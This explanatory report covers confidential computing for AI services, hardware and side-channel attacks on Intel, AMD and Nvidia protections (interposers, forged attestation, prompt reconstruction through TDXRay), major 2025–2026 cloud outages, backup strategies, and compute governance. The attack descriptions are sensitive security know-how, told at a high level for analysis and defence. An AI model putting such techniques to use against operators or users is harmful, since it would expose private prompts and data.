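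Google's Private AI Compute, described in November 2025, requires users to trust the company more. An internal Google system checks the servers' attestation on the phone's behalf. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design gives strong protection against a rogue administrator, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still choose to extract data. They considered this unavoidable, partly because Google designs the chips that process the prompts. Methods for computing on data that stays encrypted can so far handle only simple tasks, and running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

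### Where it is in use

| System | Who makes the main chips | Who controls the software | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple | Apple | Published programs, a public log and some source code |
| The same service on Google's cloud | Intel, Nvidia and Google | Apple | Published programs, once Apple completes its rollout |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google and AMD | Google | Published fingerprints of programs and a summary of the NCC Group review |
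| A rented server with a confidential GPU | Intel or AMD, with Nvidia | The tenant | The tenant checks the attestation itself |

The second arrangement dates from June 2026, when Apple announced that it would run its most demanding features in Google's data centers. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer. Writing for Google in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) said that the two companies had also built open-source host software so that outsiders could inspect the layer beneath the sealed machines. Apple keeps control of its own software in Google's data centers, and its phones trust only versions it has approved.

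NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's system, but the review excluded the AMD platform that protects the front-end servers. Researchers found serious flaws in AMD's technology the following year. Such an audit is good evidence about the parts it covers, but a sealed service can still fail through a part made by another company.

Lost speed is becoming a weaker reason to avoid confidential computing. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work on one server with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1% to 3% of their speed when answering requests. Standard software with poor settings lost 30% to 40%, mainly because it sent the GPU many small commands. Each command took about 12 millionths of a second longer with protection on, and bundling the commands removed most of the delay.

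Training a model across the server's eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower because the GPUs had to encrypt the results they exchanged. The tests didn't cover work spread over several servers, which is how the largest training runs are done. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they benefit from finding a small slowdown, but they also reported the configurations that performed badly.

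Getting the system to work properly may be harder than affording it. Cyberus Technology's *Confidential Computing in 2026* summarizes interviews with more than 40 professionals. The largest group had tried the technology, considered it moderately mature and expected to use it more widely within a few years. Checking attestation correctly was among the hardest parts, especially for customers with several clouds. The summary also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that confidential computing will secure 75% of work on untrusted infrastructure by 2029. This forecast is about demand, and Cyberus sells related technology.

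### Attacks on the memory

Four attacks published since 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory. All four required physical access to the server.

| Attack | Equipment | What researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Second-hand electronics for under $1,000 | Copied an attestation key from Intel's SGX |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | A board for under 50 euros | Got past the protection of Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP |
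| TEE.fail, 2025 | Second-hand electronics for under $1,000 | Copied attestation keys from Intel servers and other secret keys from an AMD one |
| DDRop, 2026 | A small, low-cost board | Interfered with sealed machines on Intel and AMD servers and forged Intel TDX reports |

SGX is an older Intel technology that isolates one program instead of a whole virtual machine. Intel plans to phase it out in favor of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

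WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reported that the WireTap researchers got the attestation key within 45 minutes. Battering RAM needed only limited access to the motherboard and left no trace, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works. The university said an attacker might get that access through, for example, maintenance staff or government surveillance.

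In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended these results to newer servers with DDR5 memory. They estimated that a computer hobbyist could build the equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. An attacker with such a key can sign a report stating that any machine is sealed, even one with no protection.

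The researchers also got around Nvidia's confidential mode without breaking an Nvidia chip. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own and combined it with a forged Intel report. An AI service running without any protection then passed the checks.

The weakness comes from the form of encryption that the chip makers adopted to protect much larger amounts of memory. The same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted, so someone watching the memory can learn from the repetitions. Chuang and colleagues reported that, according to Intel, no update can change this on current processors.

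The DDRop attack, which researchers disclosed in September 2026, exploits a different gap. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that a sealed machine can verify that its memory is encrypted but not that it is current. The researchers' device made the machine continue with old data as if it were new. It works at the memory's normal speed and takes only minutes to install, while earlier DDR5 devices were bulky and slowed the server, which made them easier to notice. The attacker must also control the server's software (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

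### Should physical attacks be out of scope?

Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement about the attack, that such physical attacks remain out of scope. Neither Intel nor AMD planned to release a fix, according to SC Media.

This position is defensible because the chip makers designed the technology for data centers with guards and locked doors. A remote administrator may be able to reach thousands of machines there, while a technician has to go to each one. Protection against remote attackers is worth having even if someone with physical access could defeat it with an interposer.

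But providers also sell confidential computing as protection from the provider itself. A dishonest provider owns the building, so it can choose who opens a server, turn off the cameras and take as long as it likes. The damage may also spread beyond that server, because someone with a stolen attestation key can produce valid reports for other machines, and customers would have no reason to suspect those machines.

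How much this matters depends on whom the customer fears. The insurer may worry mainly about criminals and curious employees at a hyperscaler, and confidential computing reduces both risks. It offers much less protection to a developer that keeps its weights on a competitor's premises, or to a dissident group whose government can order the provider to cooperate.

Customers can reduce the physical risk by checking more than the standard report. Chuang and colleagues describe two approaches that some blockchain projects are introducing. One verifies that a processor is in a secure data center, and the other accepts only specific processors that someone has confirmed are in safe places. Both require some trust in the people who run or inspect the building, although confidential computing was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

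Apple has gone further because it wants its system to withstand a sophisticated attacker with physical access. It takes detailed images of its servers' components during manufacturing and fits the servers with tamper switches. Only a few servers can read each request, so compromising one would expose a small share of prompts and wouldn't let the attacker choose whose. In Google's data centers, Apple keeps a permanent record of the hardware in use. For components that could leak users' data, it requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key should not be enough to pass. These measures would make an attack harder and easier to notice, but most tenants of confidential servers don't have Apple's bargaining power.

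### Attacks without opening the server

Some attacks published in 2026 need only control of the host's software, which confidential computing is supposed to withstand. *Mior* (2026) describes how the host could interfere with the start-up of AMD's protection and keep important parts from switching on, while the machine still passed its checks. The host could then read and change the sealed memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL*, another attack on AMD processors, recovered data from sealed machines through traces left in the processor's cache, despite AMD's existing fixes for a related group of flaws.

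An intruder who broke into a provider's control plane might be able to use such attacks on many servers without visiting any of them. The attacks are more worrying than an interposer in that respect, but chip makers can often fix the underlying flaws with updates. The operator has to install those updates, so a malicious operator could skip them. Attestation reports normally include the version of the chip's internal software, so a customer can refuse to send secrets to an outdated machine. Cyberus counted 58 known flaws in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP up to mid-2024, and in 81% of them the host could attack the sealed machine.

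The most direct threat to private prompts is the attack in *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026). Before a language model reads a prompt, a program on the CPU converts each piece of text to a number by looking it up in a table. *TDXRay* showed that an operator could work out the prompt by observing which parts of the table the program used, without decrypting anything. *OTRO* (2026), which tests a defense, reports that the reconstructed prompts were more than 90% similar to the originals. A confidential GPU doesn't help, because the leak occurs before the text reaches it.

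The TDXRay researchers told Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI about the problem in November 2025. They also built a lookup table whose access pattern doesn't depend on the text, and found the slowdown acceptable. Developers can adopt this defense without waiting for new chips, and they may have to, because Intel excludes both this kind of side channel and physical attacks from TDX's security guarantees.

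A correct attestation can also mislead the customer. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research into a common method of combining attestation with an encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that an attacker could show the customer a genuine report from a sound server while diverting the data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affected Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages with AI, among others.

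Apple has responded to this record by treating confidential computing as one layer among several, which seems wise after a year in which researchers broke both Intel's and AMD's versions. In Google's data centers, Apple also restricts and publishes the software outside the sealed machines, so an attacker would first have to get control of a host with no ordinary administrator access.

### Privacy from the operator or monitoring by it?

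A provider that can't read its customers' work also can't easily see when they misuse its service. If a model developer prevents itself from reading users' prompts, that privacy also covers criminals.

Safety filters can run inside the sealed environment. In Google's Private AI Compute, a filter on a sealed server checks each answer against Google's policies before the answer leaves. Google can therefore block a harmful answer without letting its staff read the conversation. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) adds that when the company needs to know how people use the service, the system is designed to give it only anonymous statistics. Google might see a rise in blocked answers this way, but it would not see who was asking.

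Misuse spread over many requests is harder to catch. Someone planning a cyberattack could divide the work into fifty questions that each look harmless. A filter that keeps no record of past requests can't connect them, and anonymous tokens prevent the company from connecting them later. The filter could keep a history inside the sealed environment, but the company would then have to store data it now promises to delete. The filter could also send flagged conversations to human reviewers under a published rule, but innocent users would lose their privacy whenever it flagged them by mistake.

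Apple has prepared a way to act against abusive devices without reading their prompts. It can limit how many one-time tokens a device gets and refuse to issue more. Each encrypted request also carries the device's longer-lived token, which would let a server reject an abusive device, though Apple says it doesn't yet use the token this way. Dittmar and colleagues warned that the missing signature check could let attackers evade such a system, so Apple would need to turn the check on first.

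None of these filters helps if a tenant rents a sealed server and installs an open-weight model, because the tenant chooses the software and can leave the filter out. The provider still knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, but a drug company and a group designing a weapon might look the same by those measures.

Attestation could fill part of this gap if the tenant had to send reports to the provider or a regulator. A report could show that the server was running an approved model with a particular filter, without revealing the prompts. *PAL\*M* (2026) proposes attested reports about the properties of large models and their workloads, using Intel TDX and Nvidia's H100. The proposal is still research, while Google's sealed filter is part of a working product.

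The *PAL\*M* design assumes that the processor and GPU hardware can be trusted. That is a demanding assumption for oversight, because the company under inspection may own the machines and have a strong reason to lie about what they are running. With a stolen attestation key, it could report a harmless workload while running something else. A regulator would probably need to inspect the hardware as well as the reports, at least until chip makers can build memory protection that withstands physical tampering by the owner.

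## How much fails at once?

A fault at one large provider can stop work at thousands of organizations for a few hours to a day. Confidential computing doesn't help, because it protects data but doesn't keep servers available. Organizations that run their own machines can also fail together if they rely on the same supplier. Whether centralization makes things worse depends mainly on how much the separate systems share, and on whether a hundred failures in one day do more harm than a hundred spread over a year.

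In a common-mode failure, one cause disables many systems at once. Cloud providers try to prevent this by dividing their networks into regions, each with its own data centers, so that a problem in one region stays there. In several outages since October 2025, that separation has partly or completely failed.

### Amazon's blank address

On the night of October 19, 2025, a fault in Amazon's Northern Virginia region started an outage that lasted about fourteen and a half hours. The region is Amazon's most popular, according to InfoQ (2025). The outage began with DynamoDB, a database service that many of Amazon's other services need. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its address in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses, and DynamoDB's entry for Northern Virginia went blank.

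Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, later explained how this happened in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. One program regularly drew up a new plan for the addresses, and three copies of a second program put the plans into effect. The copies ran in separate groups of data centers so that the work would continue if one failed. One copy fell unusually far behind. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it acted, another copy had installed a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote that plan with its own old one. The other copy, which was clearing out old plans, then deleted the one now in use.

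This error could happen only with at least two copies. The spare copies protected Amazon against a broken machine, but they also made this failure possible. The automatic repair couldn't fix the damage, so engineers had to restore the address themselves, which they did after a little over two and a half hours.

Most of the outage came after the database recovered. The software that manages Amazon's rental servers has to check in with each one every few minutes, and it couldn't do so while the database was down. When the database came back, the software tried to renew contact with so many servers that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Once engineers had cleared the queue, a backlog of network settings left new servers without working connections. A monitoring system then wrongly classified healthy machines as broken and took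 them out of service.

Servers already running when the fault began kept running. An insurer with its model on a rented server might have noticed nothing, as long as the model didn't use the database or need extra machines. But users lost access to ChatGPT and to Perplexity, an AI search service, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025) cites a report by the technology company Ookla that ranked the outage as the most disruptive of the year, with more than 17 million user reports.

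Some of the failures reached other regions. Sayer (2025) pointed out that services there had also been built on the Virginia database. Some customers couldn't sign in to Amazon's management console from other regions. For about an hour and a half, customers anywhere in the world who used one type of login couldn't run queries on Redshift, a data analysis service, because a defect made it look up their user groups in Virginia. Amazon's support site moved to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate customers because another system sent it invalid account data.

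### A maintenance error at Microsoft

On July 23, 2026, Microsoft's maintenance software disrupted traffic into and out of the company's West US region. w.media's *Microsoft Azure outage* (2026) explains that the software converts each maintenance request into automated instructions and checks that enough network connections will remain. A bug in the conversion added devices that engineers had not meant to include. The check should have stopped the work, but it presumably relied on the same faulty output. The software then removed more network routes than intended.

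A second check adds little if it starts from the first step's mistake. Microsoft's check might have caught the error if it had compared the instructions with the original request.

*Microsoft's Californian outage* (Cooter, 2026) also reported that the disruption lasted about five hours. Engineers took three hours to trace the problem and 41 minutes to undo it. Systems that communicated entirely within the region kept working, but people elsewhere in North America had trouble with Outlook, Teams and Copilot. Microsoft advised customers with critical applications to consider running them in several regions. An insurer that runs its own software on Microsoft's cloud can follow that advice, but a customer who simply buys Outlook can't choose how Microsoft routes it.

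### The November email outage

Microsoft had a much larger outage on November 12, 2026. It lasted almost 24 hours, from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 UTC the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Within about an hour, people in 74 countries and territories had reported problems to Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about outages (Spiker, 2026, *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*).

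The cause was a bug in a Windows fix that Microsoft had begun installing in July on its gateway servers, which handle connections to the email service Exchange Online and many other products. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, but under heavy load it could make a server freeze, especially a newer one with many processor cores. Microsoft's test labs used less powerful machines and a different mix of traffic, so its engineers never saw this happen.

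Three ordinary conditions then coincided. Teams traffic had moved onto the same gateway about 15 hours earlier, nearly 14% of the servers were out of service, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft first blamed the reduced capacity on an unrelated issue from the day before, but its final report attributed it to planned maintenance (Microsoft, 2026). The company says its gateway could normally have handled all three conditions together.

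When servers began to freeze, the system sent their traffic to the healthy ones, which then froze too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. With 14% of servers missing, each of the others carries about 16% more than usual. With 80% missing, each would carry five times its usual load, not counting the extra requests from people pressing "refresh".

Barriers between regions should have contained the failure but didn't, and Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) noted that Microsoft's preliminary report gave no reason. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, later listed a failed containment system along with the bug and the reduced capacity. Microsoft could move Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint to other infrastructure, so they recovered sooner than Exchange Online, which was too large to move.

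Restarting the servers was hard because waiting traffic overwhelmed each one as soon as it came back. Microsoft's tools for undoing changes were little help because this change was several months old, and its automatic recovery wasn't designed for a failure this broad. Engineers took large groups of servers out of service, restored the earlier code, and returned the groups gradually. Microsoft gave incoming messages extra time to arrive, so customers didn't lose email.

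This outage shows that central patching can also spread a defect to every machine. Providers usually install a change in stages so that somebody notices a bad one while it affects only a few machines. Staging works well against a bug that appears immediately, but here every stage looked fine until the whole fleet had the bug. An organization with its own mail server would have avoided the outage, since Microsoft says the defect was specific to Exchange Online's configuration and wasn't in standard Windows.

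### Three AI services in one morning

On the morning of September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Walker (2026) noted in an early report, *Widespread AI outage underway*, that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to fail at once. People also reported problems with Google's Gemini, though Google had not confirmed an outage.

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. SpaceX's AI division confirmed that its Memphis computing center had failed, which also affected some of its tenants. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. Anthropic, which rents Colossus 1 in Memphis, said only that an "infrastructure issue" had caused errors in Claude and that the problem ended by 9:16 a.m. Pacific time. OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at 7:43 a.m. and said it had applied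 a fix by 8:17.

The Memphis failure could easily explain Claude's trouble as well as Grok's. Anthropic uses chips there to serve subscribers, and the timing fits. But Anthropic hasn't publicly linked Claude's trouble to Memphis, and it also runs Claude in other companies' data centers. A link to ChatGPT's outage looks less likely, because OpenAI named a different fault and fixed it while Grok was still having problems. Xinhua found no public confirmation that the three outages had a common cause.

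The outages might also have been linked through customers. When one AI service fails, some of its users and automated programs switch to a competitor, which may not have enough spare chips for the extra requests. OpenAI recorded a second period of errors later that day, but no public evidence shows that extra demand caused it. Customers who plan to switch to another developer during an outage could face such a shortage, because others may have the same plan.

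### Strikes on data centers in the Gulf

In March 2026, during the Iran war, drones damaged Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) reports that a direct hit caused a fire at a UAE site and a nearby strike took the Bahrain region offline. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again on March 23. Cloudflare called the attacks "an unprecedented escalation" because active military conflict had physically damaged major cloud infrastructure.

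Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reported in September that Amazon had confirmed the damage and could not restart several of the sites. Amazon lost its Bahrain facility and one of its UAE zones, and customers had to move their work to other regions, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reported that some customers' data was permanently lost.

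Iran's Revolutionary Guard said in July that it had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon has announced that it can't restore the facility, but this doesn't confirm Iran's claim, because the drones in March had already damaged it.

Cloud regions normally consist of several zones, separate groups of data centers with their own power, and many customers protect their files by keeping copies in more than one zone. This protects against a fire or a power cut, but CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out that an attack can destroy several sites in a region at once. Amazon had urged customers in March to back up their data or move it elsewhere, but laws or contracts may have required some to keep it in the country. Rules meant to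 protect data from foreign governments can therefore prevent customers from moving it out of danger.

Dispersed servers would have been harder to find and less worth attacking. A clinic's server in a basement in Bahrain, for example, was an unlikely target. But it was still in a war zone, and if the clinic had no copy of its data elsewhere, even a burst pipe could have disrupted its work as badly as the drones disrupted Amazon's customers.

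Losing a site hurts some AI users more than others. A developer that keeps copies of its weights on several continents loses computing capacity but still has its model. A company training a large model may lose more, because it often needs a great many chips in one place. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the UAE is considering underground data centers, which would be harder to destroy from the air but would still depend on outside power and network cables.

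### Failures outside the cloud

Four days after Microsoft's email outage began, JPMorgan Chase customers couldn't log in or move money for much of the day. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the bank blamed a software bug in its on-premises hardware systems. Customers of other banks also had trouble when they dealt with Chase. Owning the machines doesn't guarantee that they stay up, even for a company with far more money and staff for computing than most.

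Kerravala counted six major outages between November 12 and 17, including Microsoft's and JPMorgan's. The one that grounded the most people began with a telecommunications failure at US air traffic control centers, where overloaded routers led airlines to cancel 12,462 flights in a day. As far as anyone knows, the six were unrelated and none was a cyberattack. They are poor evidence of whether cloud or on-premises systems fail more often, because only failures at very large organizations make the news, so a server failure at a clinic would not be counted.

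The biggest recent failure of dispersed machines came in July 2024, when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's security software runs on its customers' own computers, and the crashes crippled systems in hospitals, banks and airports around the world. PPC Land, citing the delivery company ParcelHero, put the losses of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, at $5.4 billion, which excludes losses at smaller organizations. The German broadcaster DW called Amazon's 2025 outage the most significant internet disruption since the CrowdStrike failure.

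Those machines had thousands of different owners, but they failed together because they all accepted updates from one supplier. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than two hours, but many of the crashed machines couldn't start up far enough to receive the fix, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Amazon's and Microsoft's engineers struggled to restart their fleets, but nobody had to visit every customer's office.

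AI on local machines could fail in the same way. A thousand companies that run their own models may well use the same open-weight model, the same program to serve it and the same Nvidia driver. If the next driver update crashes the chip, every company loses its AI on the day it installs the update. They can lower this risk by installing updates at different times, but a company that waits a week for others to find the bugs also goes that week without the security fixes.

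### An example with 100 organizations

How much fails at once depends heavily on these shared weaknesses. Suppose 100 organizations each run their own AI servers, and each independently has a 5% chance of a breach in a given year. On average, five will have a breach that year.

Now suppose all 100 move to one provider. Each organization's own risk falls to 1% because the provider patches faster. But each year there is also a 0.5% chance that someone breaches the provider itself, which breaches all 100 at once. The average is 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 100, or about 1.5 breaches a year, well below the average before the move.

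The average treats 100 breaches at once as exactly 100 times as bad as one, which may understate the harm of a failure at the provider. If one hospital loses its systems, ambulances can take patients to the next one, but not if every hospital in the city has lost its systems too. A simple way to account for this is to assume harm grows with the square of the number hit, so that ten breaches at once count as 100 and a hundred count as 10,000.

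The average of a square equals the variance plus the square of the average. For the dispersed organizations, the variance is 100 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75 and the square of the average is 5² = 25, which gives 29.75. For the centralized ones, an ordinary year contributes about 2 and the rare disaster contributes 0.005 × 10,000 = 50. The total is about 52, so the dispersed organizations now do better.

But those organizations were completely independent, which real ones seldom are. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year that a flaw in shared software causes breaches at 40 of them at once. The other 60 still have their usual 5% risk, so about 43 are breached in such a year. The shared flaw adds less than one breach a year to the average, but it raises the dispersed score to about 66, which puts centralization ahead again.

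| Arrangement | Average breaches per year | Average harm if harm grows with the square |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersed and independent | 5 | 29.75 |
| Centralized | About 1.5 | About 52 |
| Dispersed, with a shared flaw | About 5.8 | About 66 |

If harm grows with the number hit to the power of 1.5 instead of 2, the centralized organizations do better even without the shared flaw, by about 6 to 12. The right power probably depends on the kind of failure. Harm from theft may grow roughly in line with the number of victims, because a patient whose medical records are stolen suffers about as much whether or not thieves also took other hospitals' records. Harm from an outage is more likely to grow faster than that, because people need somewhere else to go.

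The provider's 0.5% annual chance of a total breach is harder to establish. With squared harm, the provider does better than the independent organizations only if that chance is below about 0.28% a year, or once in 360 years. Against organizations with the shared flaw, the limit is about 0.64%, or once in 155 years. Amazon began renting out servers in 2006, so no track record is long enough to distinguish these rates. People who agree on every known breach and outage can still disagree about which arrangement is safer.

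### Backups and their costs

Nobody can measure the risk of a rare disaster well, so an organization may do better to prepare for one than to estimate it. InfoQ reported that Amazon's 2025 outage started a debate among its customers about using several regions and leaving the public cloud altogether. The main options protect against different things.

| Event | A second region | A second provider | A local model |
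|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, October 2025 | Mostly helps | Helps | Helps |
| Microsoft, July 2026 | Helps if the customer controls the software | Helps | Helps |
| Memphis, September 2026 | Helps if the developer has spare chips | Helps if the provider isn't also in Memphis | Helps |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Doesn't help with email | Helps if logins and copies of mail are separate | Replaces Copilot, but not the mailbox |
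| Gulf strikes, 2026 | Helps with data already copied | Helps if its site is elsewhere | Helps if the local machine survives |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Doesn't help with crashed office computers | Doesn't help with them either | Fails if it runs on an affected machine |

A second region is usually the easiest backup, because the software and accounts stay the same. During Amazon's outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, though the copies lagged behind the tables in Virginia. The main cost is spare capacity. To survive the loss of one region, a company with two regions has to pay for twice the computing it needs. With three, each must be able to carry half the work, so the company pays for 1.5 times what it needs, and with five it pays for 1.25 times. AI chips are expensive to leave idle. A company could instead plan to rent more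 in an emergency, but other companies might be trying to rent them too.

A second provider protects against failures that affect all of the first one's regions. Suppose each of two providers is down for 0.2% of the year, or about 17.5 hours. If their failures are independent, both are down together for about two minutes a year. If a tenth of each one's downtime comes from a cause they share, both are down together for about 1.75 hours. The shared downtime makes up almost all of the remaining risk, so finding its cause is more useful than adding a third provider.

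Komaitis (2026) warns in *The Internet Is Decentralised. The Infrastructure We Depend On Is Not* that seemingly separate backups may rely on the same provider or login system. An insurer that buys Claude through Amazon and a second model through Google could lose access to both if its staff sign in to each with a Microsoft account and Microsoft's login system fails. The insurer needs a model from another developer in case Anthropic releases a faulty update. That model may interpret the same instructions differently, so someone has to test it on real claims beforehand.

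A gateway program such as LiteLLM can switch between models automatically, but everything then depends on the gateway too, and it gives attackers another place to steal keys. The insurer gains reliability but loses some secrecy with each provider it adds, much as Anthropic does when it puts its weights on several clouds.

A local fallback model works during an internet outage. A model small enough for a laptop may be able to summarize routine claims while the difficult ones wait. Its answers will probably be worse, and staff need to know when they are using it. The claims also have to be stored locally, and somebody has to keep the fallback patched between outages.

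How much of this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an hour without AI would do. Millward cites a report by Splunk, a division of Cisco that sells monitoring software. It found that 2,000 of the world's largest companies lose an average of $300 million each per year to unplanned outages, and up to $15,000 a minute. At that top rate, a day like Microsoft's in November would cost $21.6 million, enough to buy many spare chips. A small insurer loses far less when its clerks go back to reading claims themselves. For many small firms, a laptop model, a recent copy of their files and a printed list of phone numbers may be enough. A hospital that uses AI to sort urgent scans needs more, including staff who still practice sorting them without AI.

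### Rules for critical suppliers

Governments can demand to inspect a provider's disaster preparations, whereas an insurer that uses the provider can do little more than ask about them. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to keep a register of their technology contracts, consider whether they rely too heavily on one supplier, and plan how they would leave a supplier that supports important work.

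The law also lets European regulators supervise the most important suppliers directly. Their first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The regulators can inspect these suppliers, demand documents and penalize one that doesn't cooperate, but they can only recommend how to fix a weakness. As a last resort, national authorities can tell financial firms to stop using a supplier, though they seem very unlikely to do that to a cloud that much of the industry depends on.

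The UK's rules for such suppliers, which it calls critical third parties, also took effect in January 2025. The Treasury decides which companies the rules cover. Those companies have to report serious incidents to the financial regulators and test how they would cope with a severe disruption.

Such tests might not have found Microsoft's bug, which appeared only when several conditions coincided. They could do more to shorten an outage. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft was ready to restart after a failure this broad, and both had to work out part of the recovery during the outage. A regulator could require every critical provider to rehearse restarting from a near-total stop, with a realistic flood of waiting traffic. Customers would pay part of the cost of these rehearsals. Small providers would find the fixed costs hardest to bear, so strict rules could make the market more concentrated.

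Both sets of rules are about finance. Hospitals, schools and city governments may rely on the same cloud and benefit when its provider improves, but financial regulators have no duty to ask what those customers need.

### Would more competition help?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, wants to reduce dependence on a few cloud companies. In *Outage Chaos*, Mir (2026) blames recent outages on over-reliance on "a few cloud monopolists" and calls for effective antitrust laws and for interoperability rules that would make companies' products work with their competitors'. Mir argues that losing a vital service through an error can hurt people as much as a government-ordered internet shutdown.

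Antitrust would help most where it produced companies that can fail separately. Breaking up a provider doesn't do this by itself, because the new companies might keep using the same software for years, including its hidden bugs. They might also be less secure than the original, as the neoclouds that did badly in SemiAnalysis's tests suggest. A court case against a hyperscaler would take years, whereas an insurer can sign up with a second provider this month.

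The case for interoperability is stronger, because it makes most of the other remedies cheaper. Email shows both its value and its limits. Mail systems from different companies have exchanged messages for decades, so when Exchange Online failed, people with other providers could still write to one another, and their systems could hold messages for Microsoft's customers until the service came back. But those customers couldn't open their own mailboxes, because Microsoft usually had the only copy. A rule that helped customers keep an up-to-date copy with another company would have helped them more that day than a larger choice of providers.

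The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to remove obstacles to switching and phases out the fees they charge customers who leave. This also makes it cheaper for customers to keep a backup with another provider, but the law doesn't require anyone to keep one.

Switching is already fairly easy for some AI work. Many services accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's, and an open-weight model runs much the same on any cloud with suitable chips. Switching is harder when a company has built agents around one developer's tools, or has trained a custom version of a model whose weights it isn't allowed to move elsewhere. An interoperability rule could require developers to let customers export their instructions, records and training data, but it could hardly require Anthropic to hand over Claude's weights. A customer who needs Claude in particular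 would therefore still depend on Anthropic.

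## What oversight does central compute allow?

Companies that run AI in data centers can see who their customers are, measure how much computing each one uses, and cut off their access. They have used these powers against criminals and spies, and the US government is starting to use them to enforce its export controls. But the companies mostly decide for themselves what to look for and whom to tell. They also can't see how people use open-weight models on their own machines.

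A model developer can read the requests people send to its models, as Anthropic can with Claude. A cloud provider that rents chips to a tenant normally sees only how many chips the tenant uses, for how long and how heavily. The developer is therefore better placed to notice a user planning fraud, while the cloud provider is better placed to notice a tenant training a very large model.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

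A government that wants to influence AI could try to control data, algorithms, trained models or chips. The first three are information, which people can copy easily. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are a more practical point of control because they have four useful properties.

Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Colossus 1 can draw more than 300 megawatts, too much to hide from the local power company. Chips are excludable, meaning a seller or cloud provider can refuse to let someone use them, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and the hours they run. Few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the advanced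 ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print their finest features.

An appendix to the paper compares AI chips with uranium, which governments also track because it is physical and hard to produce. The comparison is imperfect because the amount of uranium in a bomb has stayed roughly the same for decades, while the amount of computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling.

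Several authors, including the first, worked at OpenAI, which many of these policies would regulate. The authors disagreed about which policies would be desirable, so the paper is closer to a list of options than a set of recommendations.

### Seeing, steering and enforcing

Sastry and colleagues group the options by their purpose for governments. One purpose is to see who is building and running advanced AI. Governments could require developers and cloud providers to report large training runs, or set up an international registry that records who owns each chip. With a registry, an inspector could at least notice if 10,000 chips were missing from the building that was supposed to hold them.

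Governments can also steer computing toward work they want. They could pay for chips for medical or safety research, help poorer countries get access, or pool resources in a joint international project. They could also try to slow AI progress overall by limiting the supply of computing. Subsidies are the easiest of these to start, because no one has to catch rule-breakers.

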